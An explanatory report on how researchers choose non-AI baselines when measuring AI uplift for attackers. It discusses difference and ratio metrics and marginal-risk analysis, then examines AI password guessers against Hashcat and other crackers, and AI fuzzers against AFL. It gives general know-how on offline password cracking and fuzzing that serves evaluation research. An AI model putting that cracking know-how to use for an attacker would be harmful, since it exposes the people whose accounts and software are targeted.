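# Choosing non-AI baselines when measuring how much AI helps attackers

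## What is AI uplift for attackers, and why does the comparison decide the result?

AI uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. In research on AI misuse, that person is an attacker, someone who wants to guess passwords, break into computers, send fraudulent email or build a biological weapon. AI companies and governments use estimates of uplift to decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. Many of those estimates come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system could seriously help someone who wants to cause large-scale harm.

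An attacker who succeeds with AI may have gained nothing from it, because the same attacker might have succeeded with a search engine, a free hacking tool or a hired specialist. Every claim of uplift therefore depends on a baseline, the condition researchers compare the AI result with. A non-AI baseline consists of conventional tools, internet search or human skill, without the AI under test or any similar system. Conventional tools are programs that work by hand-written rules, search or simple statistics, such as a password cracker that tries common passwords and their variations.

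Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. The paper prefers the neutral term "treatment effect", because AI can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

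### What would have happened without the AI

Uplift is the difference between how an attacker does with AI and the counterfactual, which is how the same attacker would have done without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a person can attempt a task for the first time only once. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to a treatment group, which gets the AI, or a control group, which does the same tasks without it. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in skill and motivation, so any remaining gap in their results reflects access to AI.

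Some researchers also use "baseline" for participants' scores before an experiment starts. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out, such scores cannot replace a control group. People improve with practice, and in a before-and-after comparison that improvement would look like an effect of the AI.

Randomisation does not settle what the control group may use. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running such experiments. The experts described control groups with basic internet search, with other software and with access to human experts. One interviewee said of the control condition that "it's always relative to something", and gave the example of research on Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so a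 study that takes autocomplete away from the control group overstates how much Copilot helps. Similarly, even a flawless trial whose control group has no tools measures only how much AI helps attackers who would otherwise have no tools.

### Difference and ratio

Researchers usually express uplift in one of two ways. The difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it. The ratio is performance with AI divided by performance without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose the ratio as the main measure of what they call harmful capability uplift and write it as

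U = HAI / H

where HAI is the performance of people working with AI and H is the performance of people working without it but with ordinary resources such as web search.

An invented example shows how much depends on H. Suppose 100 attackers attempt a task with AI and 30 succeed. Three research teams each compare that result with a different group of 100 attackers who have no AI.

| What the comparison group had | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Difference | Ratio |
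|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 25 points | 6 |
| A conventional tool in its default settings | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 15 points | 2 |
| The same tool, tuned by a specialist | 27 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 3 points | about 1.1 |

The AI result was the same in both comparisons, but one team can report a sixfold increase in attackers' success, while the team that used the tuned tool can conclude little from its 3-point difference. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is more than 12 points in either direction.

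The ratio becomes unstable when the baseline is close to zero. If 3 of 100 attackers succeed with AI and 1 of 100 succeeds without it, U is 3. One more success in the control group would lower U to 1.5, and one fewer would make U undefined because the denominator would be zero. This distortion is called a floor effect, and it occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails. A ceiling effect occurs when a task is so easy that almost everyone succeeds. If 80 of 100 people succeed without AI, U cannot exceed 1.25, however good the AI is.

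When H is zero, Vaccaro and colleagues let U go to infinity and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has turned someone incapable of the harmful task into a viable threat. They think this calls for the highest level of scrutiny. That reading is sensible if the control group's true success rate is zero. But a small control group can easily record no successes by chance, and Vaccaro and colleagues themselves list an Anthropic study with eight people per group. If people had a true success rate of 31 percent on a pass-or-fail task, a group of eight would still record no successes about one time in twenty. The zero may also disappear once the control group gets a suitable conventional tool.

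A threshold stated as a ratio can also be impossible to reach. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers make their studies large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would raise a safety concern, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. When U compares success rates, no AI system can reach 5 if the baseline is above 20 percent. In the invented example, the tuned tool succeeds 27 times in 100, so even an AI that never failed would score only 3.7 against it. Vaccaro and colleagues also favour the ratio because it has no units, which in their view makes results comparable across tasks and scoring methods, but this is true only for scales with a true zero. If experts rate two attack plans at 4 and 2 on a scale that starts at 0, the ratio is 2, but starting the scale at 1 would change the ratings to 5 and 3 and the ratio to about 1.7.

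The argument for measuring uplift as a difference is that harm comes in absolute amounts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage increase in deaths from shark attacks. Amazon researchers Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) based their decision rule on a difference in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which studies planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They count uplift as material only if AI raises a score by at least a tenth of the scale, the increase is statistically significant, and both conditions hold for plans written from scratch and for existing plans revised with AI.

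An increase in the success rate from 60 to 70 percent meets the size requirement, although the ratio is below 1.2. An increase from 0.1 to 5 percent fails it, although the ratio is 50, and few readers would call that increase immaterial for an attack meant to kill many people. The safest practice is to publish both success rates so that anyone can calculate the difference and the ratio.

### Three kinds of study

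Only experiments that compare people with and without AI measure uplift directly. In one example, the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues recruited people for the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios who had passed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in it. Each participant planned an attack in the role of a lone attacker with $7,500. In the control condition, they could use the internet through a traditional search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. A reader can tell from these details which kind of attacker the result applies to.

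Such experiments are slow and expensive. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. People in the control group also sometimes use AI, and this contamination makes the measured difference smaller than the true one. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group can rarely get the drug.

Other researchers leave people out and run an AI tool and a conventional tool on the same problem, such as a set of leaked passwords or a program with known flaws. They can easily repeat the test thousands of times. Its fairness depends partly on giving both sides an equal budget of attempts, computing time, money or working hours, and partly on how well each tool is prepared. AI researchers work on elicitation, which means getting an AI system to perform as well as it can through prompting, tools, training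 or practice. If they spend months on elicitation and an afternoon installing the conventional tool, the result reflects the extra effort as well as any advantage of AI. A win for the AI tool also does not prove uplift, because the tool helps an attacker only if that attacker would otherwise have used something worse.

Studies of autonomous agents test AI systems that carry out an attack over many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers compare the agent with automated attack software or with security professionals who attempt the same targets. When the comparison is with professionals, the result depends heavily on their skill, time, tools and motivation. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that comparisons of human and AI performance are meaningful only if researchers design and report human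 baselines more carefully, and they provide a checklist for this. An agent that matches a professional may add little to a criminal group that already employs several, but it makes a large difference to someone who could never have hired one.

### Four baselines and the attackers they stand for

The weakest baseline in common use is a search engine. It represents a motivated novice with free time and an ordinary internet connection. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, says that safety tests usually have an internet-only control group, which may use the web but no AI model. It also warns that search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with ordinary web access may still use AI.

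A conventional tool run with its default settings represents an attacker who can find free software, install it and follow the instructions, but who understands little about how the tool works and does not adapt it to the target. Many attackers with modest skills are like this, so an untuned tool is a fair baseline for them.

A tuned baseline is the same kind of tool, configured by someone who knows it well. It represents attackers with specialist knowledge, such as professional criminals and state agencies. Researchers need to beat this baseline to show that an AI method advances the state of the art in attacks, because beating the default settings may only show that the defaults were poor. But a tuned tool is the wrong baseline for novices, who could not have done the tuning. If AI lets a novice match the tuned tool's results, the novice has gained a lot even though a specialist has gained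 nothing.

The expert baseline is the performance of skilled humans on the same task. It represents attackers who have the skill themselves or can pay for it, and researchers can use it to judge whether AI could replace scarce expert labour. Even an AI system that only matches the experts could give these attackers uplift if it costs far less, because they could then attack many more targets at once.

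The right choice among the four depends on the attacker in question, not on which is weakest or strongest. The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommended that researchers say explicitly which earlier technology or way of working the AI displaces.

### The marginal-risk framework

Uplift concerns what an attacker can do. Marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technology already allows, also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society defends itself. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) contrast marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total. They consider marginal risk easier to measure because catastrophes are too rare to give reliable absolute figures.

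Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. Their subject was open foundation models, general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. They asked how much such models add to misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The procedure has six steps, which they illustrated with automated searches for software flaws:

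1. Identify the threat. Analysts name the type of attack, how an attacker would carry it out, and who the attacker is and with what resources. In the example, the attackers range from individual hackers to states.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Attackers have long found flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed other programs large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and with Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.
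3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own software, put several layers of protection around it and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Analysts compare the new situation with the existing one, or with another baseline such as a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models.
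5. Judge how easily society can defend against the new risk. Language models can also extend the reach of fuzzers, which helps defenders repair flaws first.
6. State uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of open models for this kind of attack was low. That conclusion applies to early 2024 and depends on the assumptions in the sixth step. Using the same procedure, they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open models made it much easier for those without expertise.

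Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each type of misuse that critics had linked to open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Most of the studies described their threat clearly but were weak on the comparison. They judged that four of the seven lacked evidence of marginal risk and two had only partial evidence. A study of pandemic pathogens did not compare the model's information with what was already on the internet. An analysis of cyberattacks considered neither the internet nor closed models as alternative sources of help. A study of AI-written phishing email did not examine whether the messages would get past existing email services' filters. The one complete analysis, on child sexual abuse material, first measured how common computer-generated images already were on the forums it examined and found that photorealistic ones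 made up less than 1 percent of the material.

This finding is limited because Kapoor and colleagues picked only one study for each type of misuse and did not require it to have attempted a comparison. They also stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. A missing baseline leaves the marginal risk unknown and does not show that it is small. But the gap persisted two years later, when Vaccaro and colleagues wrote that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely measure what a motivated person could do with conventional tools.

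Later researchers have adopted the idea with different baselines. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) divides an attack into seven stages and examines each for threats that go beyond traditional methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and past incidents to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. AI companies' baselines are less uniform. Williams and colleagues report that Amazon's safety framework refers to publicly available research and existing tools, while Microsoft's also includes AI models that anyone can download. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that developers have no shared baseline, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers don't consistently specify whether their baselines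 include AI systems that are already available.

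## Did AI password guessers beat conventional password crackers?

Password guessing is one of the easiest areas to compare AI with conventional tools in, because researchers only have to count correct guesses. PassGAN, an AI guesser that got wide press attention, did worse than a standard set of hand-written rules when both made the same number of guesses. Other neural networks have beaten conventional tools on average, but researchers rarely ran the conventional tools as a specialist would.

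### How offline guessing works

Websites normally store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash function turns text into a scrambled string that is impractical to reverse, so an attacker who steals a database of hashes has to guess the passwords. Cracking software hashes a candidate password and checks whether the result appears in the database. This happens on the attacker's own computer, so the website cannot block the attacker after a few wrong attempts.

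The simplest source of guesses is a wordlist, which contains dictionary words and passwords from earlier leaks. Hand-written rules extend the list by changing each word, for example by adding a digit or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. The two best-known cracking programs, Hashcat and John the Ripper, work this way.

Statistical models use leaked passwords to estimate which guesses are likely. A Markov model estimates the probability of each character from the few characters before it. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) estimates how common each password structure is, such as six letters followed by two digits, and how common each piece is within that structure. Both methods use simple statistics and no neural network, so they count as conventional methods in this comparison.

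Researchers usually measure the attacker's budget as a number of guesses, but the time each guess takes depends on the hash function. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, tried about 10 billion guesses per second against a fast hash function, using one computer with six graphics cards. Designers of slow hash functions make each guess take much longer, and against those functions an attacker who needs ten times as many guesses needs roughly ten times as long.

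### PassGAN with an equal number of guesses

In *PassGAN*, Hitaj and Ateniese (2017) tried to replace hand-written rules with a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other, one producing imitation passwords and the other trying to tell them from real ones. In 2019 the researchers published a revised version after fixing a fault that had sharply reduced the number of different passwords PassGAN produced. The revision also added comparisons with statistical models and with another neural network.

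Their main test used passwords that leaked from the gaming site RockYou in 2009. They kept those of up to 10 characters, trained every guesser on 80 percent of them and tested on the rest. They removed every test password that also appeared in the training data, which left 1,978,367 different passwords to guess. The best conventional result came from Best64, a standard Hashcat rule set.

| Guesser | Different guesses | Passwords matched | Share of test set |
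|---|---|---|---|
| Best64 | 362 million | 630,068 | 31.8% |
| PassGAN | 356 million | 298,608 | 15.1% |
| PassGAN | 2.15 billion | 515,079 | 26.0% |
| PassGAN | 5.06 billion | 630,335 | 31.9% |
| PassGAN | 7.07 billion | 676,439 | 34.2% |

In the first two rows, Best64 and PassGAN made almost the same number of guesses. Best64 matched one password for every 574 guesses and PassGAN one for every 1,193, so Best64 found about twice as many passwords. PassGAN caught up only after making 14 times as many guesses as Best64. Hitaj and Ateniese wrote that PassGAN needed a number of guesses "within one order of magnitude" of every other tool's, but 14 times is slightly more than that.

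An attacker testing 10,000 guesses per second against a slow hash function would finish running Best64 in about 10 hours, but would need almost six days to match as many passwords with PassGAN. At 10 billion guesses per second, PassGAN's 5 billion guesses would take half a second, and the difference would hardly matter.

Hitaj and Ateniese argued that comparisons should focus more on how many passwords a method eventually matches than on how quickly it matches them. They pointed out that an attacker can run the fast tool first and then let PassGAN continue, and that a cheap hard drive can store about a trillion guesses prepared in advance. This argument is reasonable when the passwords are protected by a fast hash function. With a slow one, testing each guess takes much more computation, and preparing the guesses in advance doesn't reduce it.

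Counting only unique guesses also leaves out some of the computation PassGAN needed. The network often repeated passwords, so it had to generate 50 billion to produce the 7 billion unique ones in the last row of the table.

The test set also left out the easiest part of a real attack. Before Hitaj and Ateniese removed the training passwords, it contained 3,094,199 different passwords, 36 percent of which were in the training data. An attacker could have cracked that 36 percent by trying the 9.9 million training passwords unchanged. PassGAN's best reported result on the full set was 43.6 percent. The scores on the reduced set therefore do not show how much an attacker would gain over reusing an old leak. Removing known passwords is still a sensible way to test whether a guesser can produce new ones, and it applied to every tool equally.

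### Where the gains of 51 and 73 percent come from

In the best-known PassGAN result, adding PassGAN's output to Hashcat's matched between 51 and 73 percent more passwords than Hashcat alone, according to the paper's abstract. To get these figures, Hitaj and Ateniese removed from the test set every password that Best64 had matched, then tried about 7 billion PassGAN guesses on the rest.

On RockYou, PassGAN found another 320,365 passwords, equal to 51 percent of the 630,068 that Best64 had matched. This raised the share of the test set matched from 31.8 to 48.0 percent, an increase of 16 percentage points. The 73 percent figure comes from a second test, on passwords leaked from LinkedIn, where the share rose from 17.7 to 30.6 percent. That increase is only 13 points, but it is larger in relative terms because the baseline was lower.

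The combined attack made about 20 times as many guesses as Best64 alone, because it added PassGAN's 7 billion guesses to Best64's 362 million. No conventional tool got the same number of extra guesses. Almost any reasonable guesser would find some new passwords with 7 billion more attempts, so the 51 percent combines the effect of AI with the effect of making more guesses.

The password researcher Matt Weir noticed the problem within weeks of the first version. On the mailing list for John the Ripper users, Weir (2017) complained that the researchers had not compared PassGAN plus Best64 with other methods plus Best64. The revised paper still lacked this test, although the researchers had by then produced a billion guesses from each of three other conventional guessers. They could have added any of these sets to Best64 and counted the new matches.

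Their figures also allow the reverse calculation. PassGAN alone matched 676,439 passwords with its 7 billion guesses, and together with Best64 it matched 950,433. An attacker who started with PassGAN and then added Best64 would have made about 5 percent more guesses and matched 41 percent more passwords, so it would be equally justified to report that hand-written rules improve AI password guessing by 41 percent.

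PassGAN found passwords that Best64 missed, so the two methods find partly different sets of passwords. It is unknown how many of the 320,365 extra passwords a larger rule set or a PCFG would have found with the same 7 billion guesses.

The experiment had biases in both directions. Hitaj and Ateniese randomly sampled a billion guesses from the output of two rule sets, one for Hashcat and one for John the Ripper. A real attacker would try the most productive guesses first, and the John the Ripper rules came from a collection that a security company had reordered for that purpose. Random sampling lost the benefit of this ordering and probably understated the performance of both rule sets. It did not affect Best64, because the test included that rule set's entire output.

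The LinkedIn test set, however, could have favoured the rules, as Hitaj and Ateniese acknowledged. The leak consisted of hashes, so the test set contained only passwords that tools such as Hashcat and John the Ripper had already recovered. Hitaj and Ateniese also noted that developers had refined the rule sets over several years on leaked passwords, including those from RockYou and LinkedIn. PassGAN's disadvantage at an equal budget might therefore be smaller on a leak that no rule writer had studied.

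Weir also recommended an earlier neural network from Carnegie Mellon University over PassGAN. That network, FLA ("fast, lean and accurate"), predicts a password one character at a time. Results in the revised PassGAN paper support his view. FLA matched 33.0 percent of the RockYou test set with about 750 million guesses, while PassGAN needed 6 billion to match as many.

The time needed to produce the guesses also matters. In Coalfire's *Baselining PassGAN* (2020), a tester at the security firm described attacking 207,683 real hashes with wordlists, statistical models and a home-made version of PassGAN. PassGAN took 10 to 12 hours to train, and then generated guesses too slowly to keep even one graphics card busy. A wordlist with rules took 20 minutes and cracked far more passwords. In this informal trial, the tester used the default settings for PassGAN and the statistical models, and did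 not record running times carefully. He was also much more experienced with Hashcat than with machine learning, so his comparison probably favoured the conventional methods.

### What professional crackers can do

Best64 is a weak baseline for measuring what a skilled attacker can do. Ur and colleagues showed this by hiring KoreLogic, a firm that recovers passwords for large companies, and comparing its work with four automated methods: Hashcat, John the Ripper, a Markov model and a PCFG. They used passwords that volunteers had created for earlier studies, because the firm's analysts would already have known the passwords in any major leak.

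One set contained 3,000 passwords of at least eight characters that combined lowercase letters, capitals, digits and symbols. Hashcat with Best64 guessed about 2 percent of them before it ran out of guesses. It eventually guessed 30 percent with a rule set from an experienced user. John the Ripper guessed under 3 percent with its standard rules and 29 percent with a larger collection.

Most of this improvement came from making many more guesses. Hashcat needed over 10 trillion guesses to reach 30 percent, and even with the better rules it had guessed under 3 percent after a billion. A specialist limited to 10 billion guesses would have done better with the PCFG, which had guessed 20 percent of the set by that point. Tuning a conventional tool therefore includes choosing a method that suits the number of guesses available.

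These results also weaken one of the arguments for PassGAN. Hitaj and Ateniese argued that the main downside of rules was their small, finite output, whereas PassGAN could keep producing guesses almost indefinitely. In their test, Best64 ran out after 362 million guesses. But Ur and colleagues ran some of Hashcat's larger rule sets to nearly a quadrillion guesses, so the limit came from the small size of Best64 rather than from rule-based guessing itself.

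Within 100 trillion guesses, the professionals cracked 44 percent of the 3,000 complex passwords. They also cracked 33 percent of a set of passwords with at least 16 characters and 33 percent of a set of passwords with at least 12 characters of three or more types. They cracked more of each set than any single automated method did.

The professionals trailed all four automated methods on the last of these sets until they had made more than 10 trillion guesses. Then an analyst studied the passwords already cracked and wrote new rules for the rest, and the number of correct guesses rose sharply. In a separate trial on 4,239 other passwords, the firm's private rules helped it much more than its private wordlist did.

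Ur and colleagues found that the automated tools could come close to this performance when combined. For each password, they recorded the smallest number of guesses that any of the four methods needed. By this measure, the tools guessed over 40 percent of the complex passwords within 10 trillion guesses, and the professionals never did substantially better. Ur and colleagues recommended this combination, with every tool well configured, as a stand-in for an expert attacker. Configuring the tools still takes skill, and Pasquini and colleagues later tried to automate that work.

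The combined measure understates how many guesses an attacker would need. Nobody knows in advance which tool will guess a particular password first, so an attacker would have to run all four and make up to four times as many guesses. The study also involved only one firm, whose analysts received half of each set of longer passwords to study beforehand, and it did not include a neural network. It is useful for judging AI guessers because it shows that an expert baseline can be far higher than a default one (44 percent compared with 2 percent on the complex passwords).

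### The press reports of 2023

PassGAN returned to the news in 2023, when the company Home Security Heroes trained it on the RockYou passwords and reported that it could crack a wide variety of passwords within seconds. Dan Goodin, the security editor of the technology news site Ars Technica, replied in an opinion piece that PassGAN was "mostly hype". As Tom's Guide's *PassGAN AI can crack your passwords in seconds* reported, Goodin's reason was that PassGAN worked no faster than crackers without AI. Jeremi Gosney, a senior principal engineer at Yahoo, told Goodin that conventional tools could achieve similar results, according to IBTimes UK's *PassGAN AI can crack passwords in seconds, should we panic?*

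A cracking time in seconds has no baseline. It depends heavily on password length, the hash function and the hardware, all of which would be the same for an attacker without AI. Gosney gave an expert's judgement, not a measurement, but the measurements in the PassGAN paper support it. With the same number of guesses, Best64 did about twice as well as PassGAN.

### Learned guessers that did better

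*MAYA* (Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence in favour of AI. The researchers rebuilt six neural password guessers and tested them on eight password leaks from different countries and kinds of website, using more than 15,000 hours of computing. Each guesser made up to 500 million guesses at passwords of up to 12 characters. The researchers compared the guessers with Hashcat, John the Ripper, a PCFG and OMEN (a Markov model that tries its most likely guesses first).

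The neural guessers' results varied widely. When the training and test passwords came from the same leak, FLA matched 49 percent of the test passwords on average. PassGPT, a small language model trained only on leaked passwords, matched 37 percent. The other four matched between 9 and 15 percent, with PassGAN last. Corrias and colleagues concluded that early neural guessers such as PassGAN struggle to perform as well as conventional tools, while the best learned models beat those tools on average.

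Hashcat beat every neural guesser except FLA on the two smallest leaks, from the dating site Ashley Madison and the Italian email service Libero, but fell well behind on larger ones. Corrias and colleagues attributed this decline to how Hashcat and John the Ripper generate guesses, and their explanation raises doubts about the baseline.

Hashcat applied every rule to one word before moving to the next, and Corrias and colleagues kept only its first guesses, up to the limit. If the limit were 500 million guesses and Hashcat had 1,000 rules, it could get through a list of 500,000 words but only the first 5 percent of a list of 10 million. More training data, by lengthening the word list, can therefore make Hashcat perform worse in this setup, although a specialist would avoid the problem by choosing fewer rules for the longer list.

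John the Ripper was at a different disadvantage. Its rules were in no useful order, so Corrias and colleagues drew a random sample from its output, much as Hitaj and Ateniese had done with two of their rule sets. On a large leak, the output is enormous, so a random sample contains few of the best guesses. Every tool was allowed the same number of guesses, but the researchers sorted FLA's by probability and kept the most likely ones.

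The way the data was prepared may have added to the problem. Hitaj and Ateniese had removed passwords that appeared in both the training and test sets from the test set, whereas Corrias and colleagues removed them from the training set. Almost any common password will appear in a large test set, so removing the overlap from the training set takes out the most popular passwords, which a real attacker would have. This weakens every method, but it probably weakens a rule-based tool more, because such a tool can only produce variations on the words in its list.

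The PCFG gives a fairer comparison because it is designed to try its most likely guesses first. On the leaks from LinkedIn and the web host 000webhost, which were the hardest to guess, it finished ahead of PassGPT and only a few percentage points behind FLA. On the other six, it nearly matched FLA at first and then improved more slowly. FLA's lead over the PCFG is good evidence that a neural network can beat a conventional tool given the same number of guesses. FLA's much larger lead over the rule-based tools on big leaks is weaker evidence, because an unknown part of it comes from how the researchers cut off and sampled the rules.

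It is also unclear whether the result holds for more guesses. MAYA's limit of 500 million is 20,000 times smaller than the 10 trillion at which KoreLogic's analysts rewrote their rules. Ur and colleagues found that Hashcat did comparatively poorly until it had made trillions of guesses. But in three days it made a quadrillion on a graphics card worth about $500, while their Markov model made 10 billion in the same time on a server worth about $10,000. MAYA's limit suits an attacker who faces a slow hash function, and the best neural guessers could give that attacker a real advantage. For fast hash functions, the comparison would have to give each side equal time.

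Corrias and colleagues also combined the neural guessers. Adding PassGPT to FLA helped considerably on some leaks, including RockYou and LinkedIn. On others, combining all six guessers gained only about one percentage point over FLA alone. They did not combine the conventional tools this way, so MAYA has no equivalent of the baseline that Ur and colleagues recommended.

### Language models

A poor comparison can also make AI look weak. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three language models 20,000 invented user profiles, with details such as names, birthdates and hobbies, and asked for the 10 most likely passwords for each person. The best model guessed the right password for 1.34 percent of the profiles. Simple rules reached 21.9 percent and a PCFG 31.1 percent. The paper's figures are inconsistent in places (its discussion gives 33.07 percent for the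 rules), but the gap is very large either way.

The models were TinyLlama and Falcon-RW, which have roughly a billion parameters each, and the smaller Flan-T5-Small. Rehman and colleagues did not train them on passwords and used one form of prompt throughout. They also limited each answer to between 50 and 80 tokens, or word fragments. That leaves five to eight tokens for each of the ten passwords and its number in the list, so some answers may have ended before the tenth guess. Flan-T5-Small scored the same with one guess as with ten, which suggests that its later guesses were missing or useless.

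The invented profiles are another weakness. If software composed the passwords from the names and dates in those profiles, they were unusually easy to guess with rules that join names and dates. Real people also use words and numbers that no profile contains.

The study did too little to elicit good performance from the AI models to support its broader conclusion that current language models are unsuitable substitutes for cracking tools. It shows only that three small models without relevant training did badly at this task. A larger model, or a small one trained on leaked passwords, might still beat the same rules. The PassGPT results in MAYA already show how much training on passwords can achieve.

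Zou, An and Wang (2025) reported in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* that their method outperformed its "foremost counterpart" by 13 to 36 percent, a figure that measures progress in password research rather than uplift for attackers.

Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, tested whether a model that has already learned from ordinary text guesses passwords better than one that starts from nothing. They took GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters, and trained it further on RockYou passwords. Their comparison with the earlier PassGPT and with Hashcat, for which they name the Best64 rules, gave these match rates:

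| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

PassGPT+ overtook Hashcat at 1 million guesses. At 10 million it was ahead by 1 percentage point, or 22 percent of Hashcat's score. The headline result of 22.53 percent comes from 100 million guesses, but the table has no Hashcat figure for that many. Best64 should have been able to produce them, since it generated 362 million different guesses from a training list of similar size in the PassGAN study.

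Anand and colleagues describe their Hashcat set-up in a few sentences and do not say whether they took the guesses in order or at random. Their comparison with PassGAN is also uneven. The PassGAN scores match those that Hitaj and Ateniese had published for their own test set. PassGAN's 100 million guesses in that test included only 53 million different passwords, while Anand and colleagues counted 100 million different ones for PassGPT+.

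The researchers acknowledge that they ran each test only once. Their model also differed from PassGPT in three ways, because they started from GPT-2, added layers and trained for longer, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-2's knowledge of language. The model kept most of its performance on newer passwords without further training, matching 17.72 percent of a set leaked in 2020, which was 79 percent of its score on RockYou.

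Training PassGPT+ took 30 hours on a consumer graphics card, which is feasible for an individual attacker. But that attacker could instead run Hashcat with Best64, which needs no training, and match about four-fifths as many passwords as PassGPT+ at 10 million guesses. PassGPT+ has not been tested against a larger rule set, a PCFG or a combination of tools.

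## Does AI find software flaws that conventional testing tools miss?

AI systems now find security flaws in programs that people had tested with conventional tools for years. Researchers know less about how much better AI is, because they have rarely given a conventional tool the same time and money to search the same code. The set-up of a comparison can also reverse its result. NEUZZ, an AI testing tool from 2018, did worse than a conventional tool on 20 of 23 programs in one evaluation but better than the same tool on all four programs in another.

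### Fuzzing and code coverage

A fuzzer feeds altered inputs to a program and watches for crashes and hangs, which often point to a security flaw. Most modern fuzzers are guided by code coverage, meaning how much of the program's code the inputs have run. The fuzzer starts with a few sample files, called seeds, and changes them at random. If a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and alters it further. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) lists three conventional tools, AFL, its successor AFL++ and libFuzzer, as popular fuzzers of this kind.

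Studies would ideally compare fuzzers by the number of flaws they find, but new flaws are rare, so most compare code coverage instead. Coverage is usually counted in edges, which are jumps from one block of code to another. Fuzzers that reach more edges tend to find more flaws, but a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without triggering the fault. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a calculation that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without trying the one value that makes it fail.

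### What NEUZZ added

She, Pei and colleagues (2018) built NEUZZ to replace random changes with better-chosen ones. They ran AFL for an hour, recorded which edges each input reached, and trained a small neural network to predict the edges from the input's bytes. A program either takes a branch or doesn't, so changing a byte can alter its path abruptly. The network's predictions change gradually, which let the researchers calculate which bytes most influenced a given edge. NEUZZ then concentrated its changes on those bytes.

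The paper reports that NEUZZ outperformed ten leading fuzzers, but its main test, on ten real programs, included only five of them: AFL, AFLFast, VUzzer, KleeFL and AFL-laf-intel. In that test, NEUZZ found 60 bugs in 24 hours, and AFL came second with 29. The researchers compared NEUZZ with Driller on 50 programs from a hacking contest, and with another neural-network fuzzer on four of the ten real programs. For the other three fuzzers, they used published scores from a set of programs with planted flaws.

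The size of the coverage gain depends on whether the count includes edges reached before the comparison began. On a program called readelf, NEUZZ reached 4,942 new edges, more than six times as many as AFL's 746. Both tools started from the results of an initial hour of AFL, which had already reached 4,490 edges. With those edges included, the totals are 9,432 and 5,236, and NEUZZ leads by 80 percent. The same calculation gives leads of between 0 and 38 percent on the other nine programs.

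### The 2023 re-evaluation

Nicolae and colleagues tested six fuzzers on 23 programs. They ran each fuzzer 30 times on each program for 24 hours, which took more than 11 years of processor time. Three were conventional fuzzers, namely AFL, AFL++ and a variant of AFL that uses simple statistics to choose among random changes. The other three used AI. These were NEUZZ, a successor called PreFuzz, and Neuzz++, the researchers' own version of NEUZZ built into AFL++. Each AI fuzzer could also use a graphics card, which gave it more computing power than the conventional fuzzers had.

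AFL++ reached the most edges on ten programs, the statistical variant of AFL on eight, and the original AFL and Neuzz++ on two each. AFL was ahead of NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs and ahead of PreFuzz on 18. AFL++ caused crashes in 12 programs, compared with six for AFL and four for NEUZZ.

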